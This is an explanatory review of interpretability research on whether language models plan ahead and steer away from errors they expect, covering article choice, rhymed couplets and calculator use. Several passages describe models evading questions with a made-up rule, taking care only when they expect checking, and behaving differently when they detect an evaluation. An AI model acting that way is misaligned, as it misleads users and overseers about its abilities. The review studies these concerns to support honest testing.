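# Whether language models steer away from errors they expect to make

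## What it means for a model to avoid an error it has not yet made

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one small piece at a time and cannot take a piece back once they have written it. A poor opening can therefore leave a model with no good way to continue. Researchers have found information inside these models about words they have not yet written and about whether an answer will be right. It is much less clear whether models use that information to avoid answers they would get wrong. This matters for honesty, because a model that avoids its weak spots may give a misleading picture of them. It also matters for testing, because a test can only score the approaches a model takes.

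### How a model writes, and how it gets stuck

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each token and layer are its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes two operations in each layer. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to a running total, so the activations at any layer are the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers can therefore remove or add one contribution and see how this affects the text.

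After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one, either by a random draw weighted by those probabilities (sampling) or by taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

The choice of a single token can lead a model to a wrong answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Before the first token, the model gave the right answer about half of the probability, but split it over several openings ("Saint" had 0.24, "St" 0.12 and "C" 0.13). "Mos", the beginning of a wrong answer, had 0.31, so greedy decoding picked it. Across nine chat models, the right answer had at least a fifth of the probability before the first token in between 16 and 47 percent of wrong answers. In roughly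 four fifths of these cases, however, the first token fit the right answer and the error came later in the continuation.

A model can similarly commit to a wrong answer early in a longer piece of reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. This lets a model write that a step was wrong and try another, though it often doesn't. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict wrong answers from a model's uncertainty about each token, using progressively longer stretches of the reasoning from its start. For what they call committed failure, an early stretch gave the best prediction and adding more text made it worse, as if the model had locked onto a wrong path. For other failures, uncertainty kept building and the whole text gave the best prediction. This pattern held in 20 of 23 combinations of model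 and test. When a failure is committed, a change of course has to come early to help.

A model gets its probabilities from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the strengths of its internal connections) so that it imitates a vast body of existing text by predicting each next token. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. During pretraining, the next token always comes from the existing text, so the model never has to continue a sentence it has started badly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) suggests that this weakens the pressure to plan, and that reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own words, may strengthen it.

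### Reading a signal and testing it

A probe is a small classifier. Researchers record a model's activations on many examples, label each example with some property (such as whether the answer turned out right) and train the classifier to predict the label from the activations. If it works on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. An intervention changes the activations while the model is writing. Researchers can set some activations to zero (ablation), overwrite them with activations from a different text (patching) or add a fixed pattern (steering). If the output then changes as they predicted, the activations they altered helped cause the output.

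Being able to predict a model's later output from its activations does not show that the model has prepared for that output. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that counts in twos, writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the activations at "4" could probably predict the 10 that comes three numbers later, because the 4 already determines it. But the model only needs to add two to the last number at each step, and nothing in it has prepared for the 10.

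Hanna and Ameisen also tried the comparison on real models. Each model read the first sentence of a children's story and was asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. A probe on Llama-3-8B's activations at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals was coming. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that final token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information there had determined the choice, the new animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases in every model they patched, and the original animal usually still appeared. The models could also have stored a plan at other tokens, so this does not quite rule out planning. The sentences themselves gave little sign of a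 plan, since words such as "small" and "curious" suit many animals besides a fox.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds that only some of the features a probe relies on also drive the model's output. Removing those features flipped the output far more often than removing an equal number of others. Removing features that only the probe used disrupted the probe's reading but did not change the model's behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about later text may be present simply because it helps the model predict the current token. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme at the line break in large models from three families, but found only one model whose output depended on the information stored there.

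Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one setting may not work in another, and that the mechanism it reveals may be one of several that produce the same behaviour. Still, only an intervention directly tests whether a signal affects the model's behaviour.

### Planning forward and backward

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning, which is planning in the activations with no written plan, by two causal conditions. The first is forward planning, in which the model internally represents a token or idea more than one step ahead, and this representation causes the model to produce it. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write a lead-in that the planned word fits.

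Their example of the first without the second is "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition. But the token in between is "is", which any model can predict after "The capital of Texas" without representing Austin, so the representation has not influenced the wording that leads to "Austin".

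Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, make the same distinction a little differently. They define forward planning as creating a representation that encodes something about a later word, and backward planning as using that representation to choose the words in between. They call planning successful only if the representation helps cause the model to produce the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely. The last requirement matters because an intervention might change the words in the middle of a sentence without those words making the new ending more likely, which would show influence but not much planning.

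To avoid an error, a model must meet something like the backward condition. Its representation of the coming mistake helps only if it changes the words before the mistake, and in the Austin example the earlier words were unaffected.

### A calculator and three kinds of avoidance

Avoidance is harder to study than planning because researchers can look for a planned word in the text, while an avoided route never appears there. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) compares the problem to watching someone turn left at a junction. The person may have weighed both paths, used a stored response to a familiar scene, or followed a simple local rule, and the turn looks the same in each case.

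Suppose a model with access to a calculator has to work out 4,817 × 926. It could start writing the digits of the answer immediately, which is the nearest thing it has to mental arithmetic, but it writes a request to the calculator instead.

This could be learned avoidance. Training may have penalised wrong products, so that the model now sends any pair of long numbers to the calculator. Its activations need not represent failure when it does this. Such a model would probably also use the calculator for 4,000 × 1,000, which it could have answered unaided.

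In anticipatory avoidance, an internal signal that mental arithmetic is likely to fail causes the model to change course, for example by requesting a calculator. The request should depend on this signal, regardless of what the numbers look like. If researchers suppressed the signal, the model should start writing digits instead, and if they added it while the model was working on an easy sum, the model should request the calculator. Like a learned habit, this behaviour comes from training, but it differs in that the signal triggers the request.

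Strategic avoidance is anticipatory avoidance that serves a further aim, so it varies with the stakes or with who is judging. The model might call the calculator when a mistake would have serious consequences but do the arithmetic itself when each call costs money, though it thinks its own arithmetic is equally likely to be wrong in both cases. This need not be dishonest, but it would be troubling if, for instance, the model took care only when it expected someone to check.

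Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this example in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They gave four fairly small models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator, and counted the calculator as necessary for a model on any problem it got wrong at least once. When they then offered the calculator, the models' use of it didn't match their need for it on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the problems. Qwen3-8B called it without needing it on 38.2 percent of the problems, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it but didn't call it on 39.0 percent.

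Probes could often read both the need and the coming action from the activations. Most of the disagreement arose between the two: the sign of need was there and the fitting action did not follow. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) likewise reports that probes could read the need for a tool before six models had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random case of need above a random case without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

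"Knowing" may be too strong a word for this, because the arithmetic set ranged from one-step additions to long multiplications, and a probe could do well on it by detecting how hard a problem looks. Even if the model did know, these are largely cases in which a warning failed to produce avoidance. To show avoidance, one would have to alter the warning itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) comes close, with experiments that suppress or inject the internal signal for a decision, such as a tool call, and then follow the subsequent reasoning. But a signal for "call the tool" is different from a signal for "I would get this wrong", and anticipatory avoidance depends on the second.

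A tool that looks like the safer choice can make an answer worse. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish the need for a tool from its utility (whether it would improve the answer) and its affordability (whether it would improve the answer enough to justify using it). When they made GPT-OSS-120B use web search on questions it already answered well, 32 percent of its answers got worse. To plan well, a model would have to consider the risk that a tool will worsen its answer as well as the risk of failing without one.

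### Abstention, hedging and evasiveness

Without a calculator, the model has other ways to avoid giving a wrong product. It can abstain by openly declining to answer, as in "I can't work that out reliably." It can hedge by qualifying its answer or making it less specific, as in "roughly 4.5 million", which is true here and good enough for many purposes. Or it can evade the question while hiding or misstating the reason, for example by citing a nonexistent rule against giving exact figures.

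A model can avoid giving a wrong number by abstaining, hedging or evading, but these affect the reader differently. Abstention shows the reader where the model's ability stops. A hedge shows this only in part, since a vague answer can reflect real uncertainty or a habit of vagueness that training happened to reward. An evasive answer misleads the reader about the model itself. Evasion is also the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence of the model's real reason, which the text alone seldom provides.

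### Three questions for every case

A probe can show whether a model represents a likely error in advance, provided the probe beats a predictor that sees only the wording of the question. Sion's experiment, which tried to read from a model's activations the route it had not taken in a simple symbolic world, shows why this comparison matters. His probe got both members of a matched pair right 2 percent of the time, while a baseline that used only the text and the observed choice did so 19.5 percent of the time. However, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found in *Internal Planning in Language Models* that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use, so the failure may lie with the probe or the task. Sion stresses that a failed reading does not show the information is absent.

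Testing whether that representation changes the output requires intervening on it and showing a larger effect than a random change of the same size would have. The output must also change before the error occurs, because a signal that only makes a model apologise after multiplying two numbers incorrectly has not helped it avoid the error.

To test whether the change depends on stakes or audience, researchers can hold the problem fixed and vary the penalty for a mistake, the penalty for a calculator call, or who will see the result. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a news release on the same international report, some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and alter their behaviour accordingly. But sensitivity to an audience is evidence of strategic avoidance only if an expectation of failure also contributes to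 the change. A model that calls the calculator more often when the prompt mentions a grader may simply have learned to associate the word "grader" with calculator use.

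## Choosing between "a" and "an" before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" in English depends on the word that follows. A language model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write the article first, and if it writes "a", it cannot then write "accountant" without a grammatical error. This is about the smallest possible test of lookahead, because the noun comes right after the article.

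### Larger models get "an" right

Hanna and Ameisen gave sentences like this to Alibaba's Qwen-3 family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 billion weights (0.6B) to 14 billion (14B). They used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 called for "a" and 105 for "an". They preceded each description with a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", because without one the models often wrote something other than an article.

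All the models wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the sentences that called for it. This is weak evidence, because "a" is the more common article and a model can do well by always writing it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models never wrote "an". Accuracy on sentences that called for "an" rose with model size through 4B and 8B, and passed 80 percent at 14B.

To check whether the small models couldn't find the noun, Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article and let each model continue. Models above 4B parameters then wrote the expected noun more than 80 percent of the time, and smaller ones did so moderately often. But the article is a hint, since "an" rules out most nouns, so this check doesn't fully separate the ability to find the noun from the ability to look ahead to it.

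### Finding the noun inside the model and altering it

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to see what the models were computing at the word "is". A transcoder is a separately trained network that approximates one step of a layer's computation using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Each feature tends to respond to one concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. They can then trace which features activate which others.

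In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were already active at "is", before the model had written an article. They activated other features that made "an" more likely. The noun features seemed to represent the word itself and were not specific to planning.

Hanna and Ameisen then set a model's noun features to zero where it had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing made the right article less likely and boosting made it much more likely, but almost only in sentences that called for "an". This fits the idea that "a" is the default and the noun matters mainly when the model has to override it. When they did the same to randomly chosen active features as a check, zeroing occasionally did harm, but boosting didn't help.

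Boosting also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that they had a weaker form of the same mechanism. These models had far fewer noun features active when they failed on an "an" sentence than when they succeeded, so they failed at least partly because the noun was not active early enough.

The "accountant" feature might instead raise the probability of "an" by coincidence, with no intermediate step that works out the article. This could happen if the pattern of numbers it adds to the model's running total resembles the pattern that produces "an". To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, so that the noun features could only affect the output directly. The effects became much weaker. Zeroing the noun features did less harm, and boosting them hurt about as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed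 through other features, such as those for writing "an".

### Is "an accountant" just one long word?

A model might store "an accountant" as a single unit that spans several tokens. "An" would then be the first piece of that unit, and writing it would involve no planning.

Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, in which a model completes "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The model must write "is" or "are" before the number, and it is much less plausible that a model stores "is 1" as a word. The 0.6B and 1.7B models failed when the answer called for "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and models from 8B upward got it right every time. Changing the features for the number also changed the verb in these sentences, and the effect was again weaker when the other features were held fixed.

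When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb in this task, every model gave the correct number. The smaller models mostly gave it even after the wrong verb, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction, but they didn't use the result one token earlier to choose the correct verb.

The reply is good but not conclusive, because a model could choose "is" by detecting that the two numbers in the question differ by one, without representing "1" as the answer it is about to write. The number features also appeared mostly for 1 and less often for 2 and 3. Hanna and Ameisen could not tell whether the models lack such features for larger numbers or the transcoders miss them.

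Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model wrote the feminine "la" in more than 60 percent of the sentences that needed it, and changing the noun features had little effect. Chinese puts a "measure word" between a number and a noun, somewhat like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Across ten Chinese sentences, swapping in the noun features of another sentence produced that sentence's measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, generally more often in larger models. Models seem to learn this kind of planning separately for each construction, starting with the common ones.

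### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested the same choice of article in answers to short questions, using a simpler method and 23 models with 1B to 32B parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest each noun. For each pair, they took the difference between a model's average activations near the end of the "eye" questions and near the end of the "heart" questions. They then added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token of a new question about an eye.

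The models then answered "heart" more often, and wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. Steering usually worked best at the last word of the question, though for some Llama and Qwen models it worked best at the question mark. Either way, the steering came several tokens before the article, because the question was followed by a new line and the word "Answer:".

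Steering produced the new noun much less often than a question about that noun would have. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan is spread over several tokens and layers, so a change in one place captures only part of it. Another difficulty is that the difference between "eye" questions and "heart" questions contains everything that distinguishes them inside the model, which could include a preference for "an" as well as a representation of "eye". The method has no way to hold the other features fixed.

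That may be one reason Maar and colleagues found planning even in 1B models, while the smallest Qwen-3 models in the other study always wrote "a". Maar and colleagues also used easier questions, keeping only those that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and they began every prompt with one example of each article ("a bicycle" and "an airplane").

They also ran a small test of whether a model chooses between "is" and "are" by planning the number or by working out the verb separately, which they call improvisation. Gemma3 27B, an open model from Google, read questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and completed "Now there". Steering at the question mark changed the answer from 3 to 1 in 9 percent of cases. For the question about keys, it made the model write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When they put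 "is" into the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1". The verb alone therefore could not explain the new answer, so the steering had changed the number itself.

This is evidence of planning, but only in some cases. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb about half the time and never changed the number, which looks more like improvisation. There were only ten test questions in each direction, so one question that responded to steering could account for most of the 9 percent.

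### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why a model trained to predict the next token might also represent a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it is irrelevant to the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this also helps with later ones.

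Both are possible because of how training works. At each position the model predicts the next token, and a number called the loss measures how wrong it was. Training then computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight to lower the loss. But later tokens can use the activations at position *i* through attention, so those activations affect later losses too. If ℓᵢ is the loss on the prediction made at position *i*, and ∇ᵢ is the part of the gradient that comes from the computation there, position *i* contributes

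∇ᵢℓᵢ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₁ + ∇ᵢℓᵢ₊₂ + …

The first term improves the prediction of the next token, while all the others reward the model for computing something useful for later predictions. "Next-token prediction" therefore describes a model's output at each step better than it describes what training rewards.

Wu and colleagues kept only the first term, a method they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its activations at earlier tokens, but training never adjusts those activations to improve predictions at later tokens. If it does as well as an ordinary model, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ordinary model's performance.

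The first experiment used an artificial task in which preparation helps. A small model read a stream of random numbers. Usually it had to repeat the current number, but sometimes it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten, which is much easier if it has worked out each sine as the number arrived. When the sum came up 30 percent of the time, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not far below the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model still did far better when the sum came up 1 percent of the time, even though about nine in ten of the sines it prepared would never be needed.

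The difference was small on real text. The ordinary version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, reached a loss of 3.28 (lower is better), and the myopic version reached 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33, so myopic training kept most of the benefit of earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explained most of what small models do. In the Pythia family of models, the gap grew with model size up to 2.8 billion weights, the largest they tested.

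Those models are small and old by current standards. More recently, in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave models an extra step after each token, so that one set of activations could store information for later and another could predict the next token. This lowered the loss by 0.042 in a model with 53 million weights and by 0.068 in one with 1.7 billion. However, a comparison model that had the extra step but did not separate storage from prediction showed much of the same improvement. The separation itself lowered the loss by about 0.02 at every size. Preparing for later tokens seems to compete with predicting the next one, but these results don't show the competition getting worse as models grow.

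Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position may also appear at another where it isn't needed. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks in which certain features didn't help predict the next token during the first half of the text. In that half, probes read those features least reliably when the researchers had blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing during training, and more reliably when they had allowed either one.

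None of this counts against planning in the accountant sentence. A model that represents "accountant" at "is" predicts "an" better, so even myopic training would reward it for representing the noun early. Circuit sharing may also help. Every text that contains "an accountant" trains the model to produce the noun after the article, and the model uses the same weights one token earlier. It would then mainly have to learn the link from the noun to its article.

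### How next-token training can fail to teach lookahead

A common criticism of language models is that small errors add up. If a model gets each token wrong 1 percent of the time, it will make at least one mistake in a 200-token answer more than 85 percent of the time. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that there is a deeper problem. This criticism assumes that the model has learned to predict the next token well, and on some tasks that need lookahead, it may not have.

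The example is a map with several separate paths leading out from a central point. The model receives the connections in random order, together with the start and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Only the first step is hard. The easy method is to trace the path back from the goal, which involves no choices, and then write it out in reverse.

During training, however, the model is given the correct path so far at every step. Once it has the first point, it can find each later point by looking up which connection leads onward, without considering the goal. It soon learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. After that, the model can learn to trace back from the goal only from the first step. But it gets that step right only if it traces the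 whole chain correctly, so a partly correct method doesn't improve its prediction, and training can't reach the solution gradually.

The trained models did no better than picking a path at random, even with 200,000 training examples of maps of the same shape. When given a random first step, they followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Models did much better when trained to write the path backwards. Hiding the correct path during training also worked, but only on some of the easier maps.

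Later papers narrow the conclusion. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that standard models can solve the task if trained differently, and argued that the task is hard partly because it is too minimal to learn in parts. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to predict two tokens ahead led it to reason back from the goal on a small version of the task. But in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), training models to predict several tokens ahead made them significantly worse at predicting the next one.

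The article task has a milder version of the same shortcut. When a model learns to predict "accountant", the training text has already supplied "an", so this step doesn't teach it to choose the article. But the model can learn the noun separately, from any text that mentions accountants, whereas nothing else in the map task teaches the first step. This may be why models learn to look ahead when choosing an article but fail on the map task, which looks easy to a person.

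### Avoiding an error without expecting one

The larger Qwen-3 models meet the previous section's definition of latent planning because they represent the noun before they write the article, and that representation affects which article they choose. The plan covers very few tokens, and it prevents a grammatical error. Neither study suggests that the models estimate how likely they are to make that error. The features that mattered represent "accountant" or "1", and neither paper reports a feature that represents "a" as a choice that would lead to an error.

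Ordinary pretraining gives a model little reason to steer away from errors it expects to make. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that pretraining rewards a model for predicting a fixed text, never for choosing tokens that would make the rest easier to predict. A model learns to write "an" because the text contains "an". Later training on a model's own outputs could change this, but choosing the right article doesn't seem to depend on it, since Qwen-3 models with only pretraining were slightly better at using "an" than the versions with later training.

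The models' behavior after a wrong word fits this reading. When given the wrong article, the best models still wrote the planned noun 30 to 40 percent of the time, even though it didn't match the article. The 14B and 32B models were more sensitive to grammar with verbs. When Hanna and Ameisen gave them "is" where the correct answer required "are", the models tended to write "1", which agreed with the verb but was the wrong sum.

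## Planning the rhyme of a couplet

Rhyming a couplet requires planning further ahead than choosing an article does. In the couplets that Ma and Rui studied, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break, and every word before it narrowed the choice. When Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 14B the line "Whispers of winter kiss the thawing spring", it continued with "Blossoms awaken where the frost once clung". The second line seems to lead up to "cling", which rhymes with "spring", but "once" calls for the past tense, "clung", which breaks the rhyme.

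A model could improvise the second line, writing most of it without regard to the rhyme and then finding a last word that both rhymes and makes sense. Or it could plan, choosing the last word first and then writing a line that leads to it. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes, but found that it did.

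### Rabbit, habit and green

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" with greedy decoding.

The team then traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, a relative of the transcoders in Hanna and Ameisen's work on articles, in which one feature can feed several later layers. An important group of features was active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had improvised, features for the right sound and the right meaning should have come together only at the end of the line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for that rhyme, which activated features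 for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The features for these words then fed into others at the end of the line that made the model write "rabbit".

This trace describes the transcoder's approximation of the model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the activations of the model itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the line tended to end in "habit". When they suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem, the model wrote a line ending in "green". The same change had no effect when they made it at any other token.

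Suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the middle of the line, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", with no comparison. Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "like" and found that the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which make phrases such as "like a" more likely. The planned word had therefore shaped the words before it. This is backward planning, which the example of Texas and Austin lacked.

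In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made the line end with that word 70 percent of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally ended the next line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

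These results show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the transcoder may have missed these features, or the model may have chosen the rhymes without planning. They also report that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes.

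Weak evidence suggests that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, does the same. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces a tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. On a simple couplet, the text indicated that the model was already planning to end with "rabbit". Like a probe's reading, this doesn't establish whether the planned word affects the rest of the line.

### The rhyme word and the line break

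Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because Anthropic does not release the model's weights. Several teams have tried it on open models, and they have mostly disagreed about the line break.

Maar and colleagues ran the largest test, on the same 23 models they used for articles. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", and had another model write 105 first lines for each family. They used 85 of these lines per family to compute the average difference between two families. As they had with articles, they then used this difference to steer one token in each of the other 20 lines, and had the tested model write a second line 50 times for each.

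Steering the last word of the first line produced the new rhyme in every model. Except in a few models that rhymed badly anyway, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Google's Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. One feature in Gemma2 9B fits this result. It responds to words that rhyme with "night" and is also active at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not after the second line, when no further rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at the line break did not work, a similar feature is no more active at the line break for "night" rhymes than for others.

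Ma and Rui asked separately whether the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. In ordinary text, a probe for the token eight places ahead did no better than guessing common words. In couplets, a probe at the line break could often read the coming rhyme, and in large models it did much better than a probe one token later. In the Gemma-3 family, this advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models also showed a clear advantage, but models up to 8B in those families did not.

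Ma and Rui then patched the models. They paired first lines that differed only in the last word, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and overwrote the activations at one token of one line with those from the other. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other line's rhyme 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3 models up to 32B and Llama-3 models up to 70B, it had almost no effect. Patching the line break at every layer changed the rhyme in 2 percent of completions from Llama-3.1-70B, while patching the rhyme word at every layer changed it in 75 percent.

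In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme appears to move from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching the rhyme word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced this move to five attention heads, the separate channels through which attention works. At the line break, three of them took almost all their input from the rhyme word. Replacing the output of those three changed almost nothing, but replacing the output of all five gave the new rhyme 46 percent of the time. In a stricter test, Ma and Rui let through only what the five heads had picked up from the rhyme word. This gave the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break, while randomly chosen heads had no effect.

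The 63 percent figure is rough because it comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 completions each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. Gemma3 27B can also get the rhyme from either the line break or the rhyme word. When Maar and colleagues blocked the second line's access to just one of these, the model could still rhyme, but it failed when they blocked both.

Tests on smaller models found no role for the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to repeat the Claude experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one prompt, the third line of a poem ended in "about" and the fourth read "And found a hidden passage", with only the last word missing. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and injected a feature for "around". The probability of "around" stayed at about one in 20 million when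 this was done at any of the first 30 positions, but rose to 46 percent at the 31st and last.

The sharp peak, which resembles the result from Claude, was at the last token of the prompt. Only the rhyming word was left to write, so there were no words in between to plan. Jacopin originally presented this as a replication of the planning site. A July 2026 correction limits the claim to the shape of the peak and states that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

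*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports a larger test in which small models composed whole lines. Across 8,640 lines, changing the activations at the line break did not change the rhyme. The change almost completely controlled the next token, so it was strong enough to affect the text, but its effect faded within the line. The paper offers three explanations: the models may be too small, the transcoder may miss their plans, or they may choose the rhyme only when they get to it. It estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times larger than these models, so the results don't count against planning in Claude.

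### Whether the words in between lead to the rhyme

Changing the last word shows at most that a model planned forward. Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words before it. After a line ending in "brick", one model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They deleted the first line and the word "trick", then had the model complete the second line. With "brick" gone, if the model still tended to write words ending in "-ick", the rest of the second line must have made them more likely. All the models returned to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When Maar and colleagues had steered the model towards a new rhyme, completing the line this way produced the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines produced theirs.

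The steering sometimes changed the line well before its end. One first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Planning would produce this kind of change, but steering may also have introduced a theme. Many "-ight" words relate to light and darkness, and the average difference between two rhyme families probably includes some of that meaning. A line about golden things in the sky may well end in "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme.

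Hanna and Ameisen got a less encouraging result from Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8B and 14B models then wrote the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, while the 14B model normally rhymed about 60 percent of the time. The middle of the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

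But the new middle did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original middle did. Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the original and steered versions of the line, without the last word, and kept steering towards the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about equally often from both versions. Without steering, they completed the steered version with the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. This looks like forward planning with little or no backward planning.

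A difference between the two tests could explain much of this. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, which pushed the model strongly towards the new rhyme whatever the middle of the line was. That could hide a small contribution from the middle. Maar and colleagues kept only the middle, which would reveal even a small contribution, but a model can beat chance on their test without planning much. Together, the results suggest that in open models the middle of the line often makes the rhyme more likely, but seldom by much.

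Hanna and Ameisen also traced how the larger Qwen-3 models arrive at a rhyme. The models begin the second line with little planning. Towards the end of the line, features signalling that it is nearly over become active. These make the model attend to the end of the first line, which carries the rhyme's sound to where it is needed. When the researchers boosted these features early in the line, the rhyme came more than two tokens too soon, and some lines contained several rhyming words, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, the models larger than 0.6B rhymed less than 20 percent of the time on couplets they had previously rhymed correctly.

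In a few couplets, the researchers found something closer to a plan. For example, a feature for "night" was active before Qwen-3 14B wrote "in the night". They boosted such features in ordinary stories to see if the model would prepare for the word. Sometimes it did, writing "had a recurring dream" when they boosted the feature for "dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10 percent of the outputs contained the word, made sense and had a lead-in that suited it. Where this kind of planning occurs, it covers a short phrase at the end of the line.

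A good rhyme does not prove that a model planned it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot line, and the model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". "Habit" was also one of Claude's two candidate rhymes. But suppressing Gemma's features for "habit" did not change the words before it, so the paper concludes that the model was probably improvising.

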